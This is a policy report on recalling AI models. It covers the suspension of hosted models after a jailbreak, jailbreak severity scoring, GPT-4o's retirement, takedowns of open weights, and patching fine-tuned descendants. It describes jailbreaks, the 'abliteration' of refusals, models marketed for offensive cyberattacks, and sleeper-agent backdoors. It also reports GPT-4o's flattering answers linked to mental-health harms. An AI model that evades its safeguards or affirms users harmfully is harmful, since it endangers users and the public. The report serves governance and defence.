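Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few customers can have built much on it. Losing Mythos was probably worse for those defending computer systems. Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), and many companies with access were using it to look for vulnerabilities. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that the ban had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it.

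Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers learned to make full use of such models, and that the restriction shortened that time. She also warned that a broad ban could split security teams with foreign members and push people towards workarounds that are harder to see. Another expert thought AI companies might become less willing to let the government test their models if a disputed finding could lead to a shutdown.

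The order also alarmed politicians abroad. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister of France, compared AI to electricity and pointed out that others can shut off infrastructure they control. If governments and companies respond by moving to models they run themselves, the next time American providers need to withdraw access to a model, the withdrawal will affect less of the world's AI use.

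### Was the bypass serious enough?

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an exploit. It also said that no provider can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a general rule of recalling a model over one would halt nearly all new releases of leading models. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. When the order arrived, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence.

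David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's side on X the next day. He said the jailbreak had breached the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so Sacks thought a way around the barrier had to be considered serious. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

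The blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes Sacks as calling this "a reasonable safety request" and saying the administration had acted reluctantly. Sacks denied that the order was related to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Reece found it hard to believe that the mistrust between them had played no part.

The administration may have had another reason. The news outlet Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would help explain why the order covered both models and singled out foreigners. But it was unclear what evidence officials had, and Anthropic said the White House hadn't raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak.

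The main disagreement was over what to measure. Anthropic looked at what the technique had produced, while Sacks worried about what it might produce from an unusually powerful model. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market posed less risk because none was more capable than Mythos. If so, showing that weaker models could repeat Amazon's results wasn't enough, and someone also had to check whether the technique worked on the harder tasks that only Mythos could do.

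Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability. The government's later conduct lends this some support, because it lifted the controls after a fix aimed at this one technique, even though Anthropic had said openly that people would find others. But the promises of closer cooperation may also have satisfied officials. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published four days before the controls ended, still described the severity as contested.

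O'Brien, Ee and Williams had imagined a jailbreak that would justify a complete shutdown, in which a company's filters fail repeatedly and users obtain a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping access open to approved customers but rejects the idea because attackers could break into their accounts. Fable 5 is not known to have produced anything comparable. A brief restriction while experts tested Amazon's technique would have been reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't justify cutting most users off from both models for almost three weeks.

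### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic responded to the dispute by drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
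| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Assessors can raise the result but can't lower it. They might raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another.

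The score depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in the Log4j software component. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious. The same result today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

A zero on that axis ends the assessment at CJS-0. If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 bypass is right, the bypass would have scored zero or close to it. But the rule could end an assessment too early. If the first people to find a jailbreak use it only for easy tasks that other models can do, assessors could give it a zero before anyone has tried it on harder ones, which was the possibility that concerned Sacks. The scale would work better if assessors had to test a jailbreak on the model's most dangerous abilities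 before scoring it.

A jailbreak's severity level also doesn't determine whether to withdraw a model. For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary safeguards as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it doesn't promise to suspend the model. CNAS goes further and would match the response to the risk, with options ranging from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access.

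CNAS would also have the government score jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. One of CNAS's four scoring axes is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or throughout a long task the model carries out on its own. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, although a jailbreak that lasts through a long task could let a model carry out much more of an attack.

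Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares scoring jailbreaks with the software industry's Common Vulnerability Scoring System. For years, US federal agencies used that system to decide how soon to repair software flaws. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced it for that purpose, because a flaw can be severe in theory even if attackers aren't exploiting it or can't reach the affected system. A jailbreak score has the same weakness, since the same technique may be harmless in a customer-service chatbot but dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers. A host that knows how its customers use a model could therefore restrict the riskiest uses first and leave the chatbots running.

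The article also questions whether AI companies should run a scale that rates their own products. Its author would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, but is also a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project. A government can't treat the mere existence of a jailbreak as grounds for recall, whoever runs the scale. The article cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

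### Retiring a model that people are attached to

Retiring a hosted model is meant to be permanent, and it usually happens after people have had a long time to get used to the model. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed it for most users. OpenAI brought it back as an option within days because so many people objected.

In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of protest on X. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it, for example in creative work. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how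 common such feelings were.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now offered more of the warmth and creative help that people had missed. Retiring old models would also let it concentrate on the ones most people used. (For every hundred million daily users, 0.1% is still 100,000 people.)

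OpenAI didn't give safety as a reason for the retirement, though there are signs that it may have been one. An entry in the OECD's incident database, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, links the retirement to eight lawsuits. The entry, whose text is AI-generated, reports allegations that the model's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". A member of OpenAI's technical staff had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. The April 2025 rollback had therefore returned users to a model that some people at OpenAI later considered unsafe in a similar way.

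OpenAI withdrew access to GPT-4o in stages. In January, it said that nothing was changing in the API "at this time", and developers could keep using dated versions, called snapshots. Other forms of access ended over the following year.

| Date | What OpenAI withdraws |
|---|---|
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT for most users |
| February 17, 2026 | The API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT |
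| April 3, 2026 | GPT-4o in custom chatbots made by business and education customers |
| October 23, 2026 | The snapshot from May 2024 |
| January 14, 2027 | The snapshots from August and November 2024 |

Developers get about 11 more months of GPT-4o than most ChatGPT users did, but only in older versions. Wu points out that OpenAI never published a dated snapshot of the later version that ChatGPT users had known. Some customers may also be able to pay for dedicated capacity after the official shutdown. This continued access fits the routine retirement that OpenAI described better than a response to an urgent danger, since anyone could build a companion app on the remaining snapshots.

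The campaign to keep GPT-4o was still active eight months after the model was withdrawn. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), reported a supporter's proposal that OpenAI publish the weights of its retired models, but not their training data or methods. If OpenAI did so, it could no longer withdraw GPT-4o from use.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* reports one critic's view that the users' campaign against the model's retirement was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it. That may be true of some users, but people also object when a company removes a tool they have built their work around. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that users also had specific demands about how OpenAI should manage changes to its models.

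How long people have had a model seems to strongly affect whether withdrawing it causes a dispute. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update after a few days, and Wu's account of the major disputes over access to GPT-4o doesn't include that episode. Both disputes in the account came after the model had been in use for more than a year. A provider that suspects a fault therefore has good reason to act early.

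### What withdrawal can't undo

Withdrawing a hosted model also disables copies that other fixes may miss. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on its servers on the same date as the model they came from. When the last GPT-4o snapshots close, customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working too, even if their owners do nothing. In the formula for protected use, the share of copies reached and the share of harmful cases stopped are therefore both 100% for access through OpenAI's servers.

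Customers with harmless fine-tuned models also lose them, and replacing them may be difficult. OpenAI is closing the service that lets customers fine-tune models themselves, and existing users can't start new training jobs after January 6, 2027, eight days before the GPT-4o snapshots shut down.

Withdrawal is complete only if every company that serves the model takes part. Customers could also get Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and Anthropic had to arrange its return to those services separately. Partly for this reason, O'Brien, Ee and Williams advise developers to be careful about sharing weights with partners. Their framework covers only models whose developer, or another company in the supply chain, still controls access.

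Even a complete withdrawal affects only future use. If Fable 5 had written a working cyberattack for someone on June 10, that person would still have had the code after the model was turned off on June 12. O'Brien, Ee and Williams consider the theft of weights similarly irreversible, since the thief can run the model anywhere. They suggest that some safeguards should act automatically, because the user may already have a dangerous answer by the time a person has reviewed it.

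Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove models that competitors have already distilled from it by training them on its answers. Tom's Hardware reports that suspected Chinese access to Mythos raised the possibility of such distillation. A distilled model has its own weights and runs on its owner's servers, so shutting down the original does not affect it. However, if a guard had blocked dangerous answers from the start, the competitor would have had less to copy.

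## Can published weights be recalled?

Nobody can recall published weights the way a provider can withdraw a hosted model. A developer can delete its own upload, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove copies that others have posted, but copies on private machines keep working. In three well-known cases, the removed model or a closely related one remained easy to download. A takedown can still make a model harder to find, which matters most in the first days after release and for models too large to run at home.

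### What a takedown changes

Weights are an ordinary file, and a downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer. Deleting the original therefore affects only the number of copies people make afterwards. Suppose people already hold C copies and make d more each month, and a takedown stops a share r of later downloads. After T months, the number of copies is

C + (1 − r)·d·T

If a model has a million copies and gains 100,000 a month, it will have 2.2 million after a year. A takedown that stops 60% of new downloads reduces that to 1.48 million, or 33% fewer. If the same takedown comes when only 50,000 copies exist, the total after a year is 530,000 instead of 1.25 million, or 58% fewer. These numbers are invented and ignore copies that people delete. In both cases the takedown removes no existing copies, and the share of new downloads it stops depends on how easily people can find the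 file somewhere else.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The company Runway released the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2022. A dispute over removing it began almost at once, for reasons unrelated to safety. Stability AI, which had paid for the computing, asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property and then withdrew the request, according to the Hugging Face discussion thread *Legal issue(s)*.

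A safety reason to recall the model emerged a year later, in December 2023, when researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train it. The researchers knew they couldn't erase the model, but Fortune (2023) reported that they wanted it gone from all but the darkest corners of the internet. Researcher David Thiel suggested that legitimate platforms stop offering it for download.

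Runway's copy disappeared from Hugging Face in late August 2024, after two AI safety experts asked the platform why it still hosted the model. People had downloaded it more than six million times in the previous month, according to their IEEE Spectrum article, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face told them it hadn't removed the model and referred them to Runway, which didn't reply. Civitai, another sharing site, still offered the model and hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai said it would remove the original model only if there was evidence of misuse.

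The model was soon back on Hugging Face too. By September 7, 2024, a volunteer account had posted a mirror, a copy of the deleted page and its files. The download counter on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page has stood at 3.77 million, and Hugging Face later showed 2.36 million. The counter can fall because it covers only recent downloads. It also includes repeat downloads by the same machine, so there are fewer people than downloads. Even so, one mirror had more than half the traffic that the original had just before its removal.

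The mirror was easy to find. When the user aki0327 posted in Hugging Face's forum about an error on Runway's old page, another user replied with the new address. Other copies exist, including an "archival re-upload" by ZXC172, who writes in the description that Runway took the original down.

Stanford's more modest goal was achievable, but only if the platforms acted. Runway deleted its own page, which didn't commit Hugging Face to doing anything. A platform that had decided to ban the model could have quickly found files identical to the original by comparing short digital fingerprints. This would have caught exact copies posted under the model's own name, though not compressed or merged versions, which have different fingerprints.

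### WizardLM-2

Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, a language model that its researchers in Asia published in April 2024. The company deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. According to Android Authority, the team said it had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. Microsoft also required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024).

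In the few hours before Microsoft withdrew the model, several people downloaded it, and they reposted it on the same two sites. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. At least one hosting company, OctoAI, also offered it as an experimental model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI kept it available after Microsoft's withdrawal and ran its own toxicity tests.

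The model might have passed the test it missed, so the surviving copies may have done little harm. But if the test had revealed something serious, Microsoft still couldn't have recalled them. The withdrawal also drew attention to the model, which probably encouraged people to save a copy.

### The stripped versions of GLM-5.3

In both of those cases the original publisher changed its mind, but in early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a model whose publisher wanted to keep it up. An account called Audnai had "abliterated" GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, by removing the internal direction that produces refusals. The modified model's name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber".

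Another of Audnai's models, with the same name minus the last three words, was still on the site in November. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the news site Transformer, that users had to accept conditions before downloading it and that Audnai claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Audnai also offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, a model from another Chinese company. A different account offered a model derived from GLM-5.3 and "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types).

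In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which indicate that someone has removed their safeguards. That is about one in 500 of the 3.27 million public models on the site in November. The count doesn't measure how much people use these models, and some are probably duplicates or too weak to be dangerous.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A general model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for those purposes, which may explain why most of the 6,500 remained. That doesn't explain why the platform removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and kept others, and Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about this.

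Critics worry about how easily people can get these models. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called them "certainly problematic" because they give anyone, whatever their intentions, abilities close to the best available. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he considers that different from offering models without safeguards to everyone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*.

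Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process only "turns a model into an answering machine". He regards safety training as censorship and claims that most demand for models modified this way comes from legitimate research. Woodward agrees that they help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. Andrew Arditi, whose work on the refusal direction made abliteration possible, says he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing every safeguard.

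Both sides have a point, but tools like Heretic weaken the practical case for takedowns. Taking down ready-made stripped models keeps them from nearly everyone when removing a model's safeguards takes an expert several weeks, but it delays an attacker by only an evening if an amateur can do the work in that time and the original weights are still online. A platform could reasonably remove models advertised for crime, since legitimate researchers lose little by it, but it shouldn't expect the removal to stop anyone who is trying hard.

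Takedowns leave copies behind even when everyone agrees that a file is harmful. In November 2026, a security researcher found five models on Hugging Face containing malicious code, including a hidden Windows program that gives an outsider control of the computer. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that people had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that one copy was still available on Ollama, a service for running models at home. The people who downloaded these models would want to delete them if told about the malicious code, unlike someone who downloaded a model for hacking.

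### Can a licence bring weights back?

Some developers have tried to keep legal control after release. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which allows free use except for a list of harmful purposes. The licensor reserves the right to restrict use that breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. Users must also make reasonable efforts to use the latest version.

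Nothing in a file of weights lets the developer enforce those terms, although they read like a recall clause. The developer can't remotely restrict a copy that never connects to its systems. It would have to find the user, prove a breach and go to court, probably in another country. The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would have been an obvious occasion to invoke the terms, but IEEE Spectrum's account mentions no attempt to do so, and a mirror by flishh still displays the licence beside the weights.

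The clause about the latest version also depends on someone maintaining the model. Stability AI, which released the later versions of Stable Diffusion, told IEEE Spectrum that it had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. Runway released that version and later took it down. A user trying to follow the licence would have had trouble working out whose latest version it meant.

Platforms can enforce licences more easily than developers can, because they control the download page. A co-founder of Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on the grounds that political uses violated the terms of separate software it depended on. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up. Platforms can remove only the copies they host, and they remove only those they notice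 or choose to pursue.

Many recent models have no recall clause in their licences. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence lets people use, change and redistribute a work for almost any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice.

### The European Union's power to order a recall

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or "withdraw or recall the model". The Commission's *Article 93* page, current to July 27, 2026, shows no change to the article from that year's package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus.

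The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes talks with providers as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers to be used if talks aren't enough. Those powers include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. If a provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

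Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to return a system that deployers already have to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Both definitions refer to AI systems, but Article 93 applies the terms to models, so lawyers may dispute what withdrawing or recalling a file of weights would require.

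An open-weight model can be withdrawn, at least in part. The provider can delete its page for the model, stop offering the model through its API and ask platforms and hosting companies to stop distributing it. That would probably stop most businesses from adopting it, since few would build a product on a model the Commission had ordered off the market. But Article 93 is addressed to the provider, so it gives the Commission no direct power over a volunteer who has posted a copy.

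A recall would achieve much less against private copies. The provider has no list of who holds them and no way to disable them. The Act's definition of a deployer also leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a hobbyist's copy may fall outside a recall. Because a recall only has to aim at return or disablement, a provider might comply by warning users and asking them to delete their files. Someone using the model for extortion would ignore that request, though most companies with lawyers would follow it.

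These limits make the power more useful before release than after. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one. If the Commission's concerns lead a developer to delay publication or keep the model hosted, no recall is necessary.

### Does a recall remove the ability from the world?

Even if every copy of a dangerous open-weight model were deleted, another model would probably have the same abilities within months. An ability that a company withholds by keeping its model hosted would probably appear in an open-weight model just as soon, because open-weight developers have been catching up.

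In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the delay for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June) and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw. They also attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

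| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Network attack | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates an overall delay of four to seven months for the leading open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. It also didn't try to optimize the open-weight models' performance, so the true delay may be slightly shorter. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

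A US government evaluation, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also found the model about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier, but far behind the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks that weren't framed as malicious.

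GLM-5.2 didn't lead the open-weight models for long, as Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench in a later test by CAISI. On August 14, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

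Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench. That is close to the score CAISI gave Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, though Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently. AISI had warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview represented. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, roughly matched it on this test in about four months. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored much higher, at 78.0% in Z.ai's comparison.

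The two-week delay didn't produce safeguards that lasted. In an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In a separate set of tests, after the researchers had removed GLM-5.3's refusals, it complied with every harmful request. The study also found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but others have also found the model unusually capable. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex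 cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Recalling GLM-5.3 would be especially futile because another well-funded team could get at least some of the same abilities by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights have been public since June. Z.ai built both models from the same base model and attributes all of GLM-5.3's improvement to more post-training, which included practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Another team could train GLM-5.2 in a similar way, though it would have to build its own practice tasks and pay for the computing. To remove these abilities, a recall would also have to cover GLM-5.2, which looked less dangerous when Z.ai released it.

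Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the US government regulated the wrong thing. In June, the government cut defenders off from Mythos, while anyone could download GLM-5.2, which he considered nearly comparable, and use it without a provider monitoring them. CAISI's results suggest that GLM-5.2 was further behind Mythos than he claimed, but his objection became stronger once GLM-5.3 came out. Restricting a hosted model now delays attackers by a few months. AISI considers that delay valuable because defenders with access to the best closed models can use the time to find and fix flaws first.

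Takedowns can still limit the use of the newest models because those models are so large. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on a home computer, so anyone who has downloaded it can use it without a hosting company. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's data-centre chips, which few individuals own, and most people who want to use such a model have to rent either the model or the machines to run it. If hosting and cloud companies refused to serve a recalled model, many people who had the file couldn't do much with it. Saxe expects criminals to rent out access instead, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords. The police can at least find and shut down a criminal host.

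### What people gain from weights nobody can recall

Permanence makes a dangerous published model hard to deal with, but it is also a large part of why ordinary ones are useful. AISI notes that people can run such a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire. Safety researchers also need access to weights for some experiments, including some of AISI's own.

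When Hugging Face suffered a break-in involving OpenAI's models in 2026, its security team tried to analyse the evidence with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained malicious commands. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* describes how the team instead used GLM-5.2, which it could run without depending on those providers. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, also says its models have found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in open-source software, including parts of Linux. Recalling GLM-5.2 would have taken it away from these defenders too.

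A developer could try to make weights revocable by publishing them in encrypted form. Protected hardware would decrypt the file only after checking with the developer that the user still had permission, which the developer could later revoke. But users would then depend on the developer's servers and lose much of the privacy and stability that attracted them to open weights. They also couldn't freely inspect or modify the model. And if anyone extracted the decrypted weights and posted them, the developer could no more recall them than Microsoft could recall WizardLM-2.

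Staged release is less ambitious and already in use. During the two weeks before publication, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments. It could still change the model, cut off a partner or cancel the release during that time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. Two weeks is short for an irreversible decision. Anthropic's study came out about a month after the planned release date, and a longer period of restricted access would have let Z.ai see the results in time to act on them.

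## Do fixes reach models already fine-tuned from the original?

A fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach the models people have already made from it unless someone applies it to each one. Applying it can be easy. In several experiments on models of up to nine billion weights, researchers added a ready-made set of weight changes to a fine-tuned model and restored most of the refusals it had lost, with little effect on its new task. It is harder to get the thousands of people and companies who maintain these models to apply the fix and test the results. A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers avoids much of that problem, because it can patch them all itself.

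### The size of model families

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, using the links uploaders record between a model and its parent. One of the smaller families it shows, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 147 members in five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from IBM's original, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned. Only two of them, both fine-tuned, had descendants. Many families consist mainly of models made directly from one popular original, but some chains run to nearly 40 generations.

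The map leaves out descendants whose makers didn't record a parent and models that nobody uploaded, such as those a company keeps in-house. It is also out of date, because Hugging Face had 3.27 million public models by November 2026.

Descendants account for a large share of use as well as uploads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimates that 21% of downloads from Hugging Face go to models made by supervised fine-tuning, 16% to models made by continued pretraining and 4% to compressed models. Some of these are probably the original developers' own work, because a company that turns its pretrained model into a chat model creates a descendant. Even so, a developer who corrects only the original file will miss many of the copies people download.

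### Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

A fine-tuned model can also be less safe than the original, even when nobody intended it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary, harmless data can make it comply with harmful requests. This is likely because refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, which such training can change.

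Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, found the same effect in Llama 3 (eight billion weights) and Qwen2 (seven billion). They tested versions fine-tuned on 12 harmless datasets against three collections of harmful prompts. The original models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of the prompts in each collection, while the fine-tuned versions averaged 19% to 31%.

The results behind these averages varied widely between datasets. On one collection, AdvBench, a Llama model fine-tuned to sort news articles by topic gave harmful answers 0.8% of the time. A model fine-tuned on OpenHermes, a general set of instructions and answers, did so 85.6% of the time. Training on thousands of examples in which the assistant always follows instructions may teach a model to comply with requests in general, whereas training it to sort news articles gives it little chance to learn this.

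Specialist data can do similar damage. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3 on conversations between patients and doctors raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 1.2% to 38.9%. A clinic that built an assistant this way would have had no reason to suspect that its data would make the model less safe.

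The effect also appears in the newer Qwen3, but not in every model. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on four classification and reasoning tasks. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 29% to 42% for a small Qwen3 model but only from 23% to 24% for GLM-4, an earlier model from the makers of GLM-5.3. The increases are more informative than the rates, which can differ greatly between studies. For the original Llama 3, Wang and colleagues report harmful answers to 41% of prompts from a collection called BeaverTails, and Aliev and colleagues report 4%, although both used the same automatic judge.

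A parent model's general level of safety seems to carry over to its descendants. Of the five original models that Wang and colleagues tested on BeaverTails, GLM-4 gave harmful answers least often (21%), and its descendants had the lowest rate among the descendants (22%). The smaller Qwen2.5 model had the highest rate (46%), and so did its descendants (57%). Five families are a small sample, but the result is unsurprising because a descendant starts with all of its parent's weights. For the same reason, it will probably share the parent's more specific faults unless fine-tuning happens to change them. The hidden behaviour that Anthropic planted in its "sleeper agents" survived training meant to remove bad behaviour, so training with legal documents can't be relied on to remove such a fault by accident.

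### How a patch can be moved

When a developer patches the original model, the maintainer of a fine-tuned descendant can repeat the fine-tuning on the patched version. This works only if the maintainer still has the training data, and the fine-tuning may weaken the refusals again. Alternatively, the maintainer can keep the descendant and add the patch's weight changes to it.

Let B stand for the original's weights, t for the changes the maintainer made by fine-tuning and d for the changes in the developer's patch. The descendant is then B + t, the patched original is B + d, and the patched descendant is

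B + t + k·d

where k sets the strength of the patch. If the developer publishes d as a separate file, the maintainer only has to multiply it by k and add it. If the developer publishes only the new model, the maintainer also needs the original's weights, to work out d by subtraction.

Suppose a model has only two weights. It does the maintainer's task well if the first weight is 5, and it reliably refuses harmful requests if the second is at least 3.

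| | Compatible changes | Conflicting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, B | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Fine-tuning, t | (3, 0) | (3, −1) |
| Patch, d | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Descendant, B + t | (5, 1) | (5, 0) |
| Patched original, B + d | (2, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Patched descendant, k = 1 | (5, 3) | (3, 2) |
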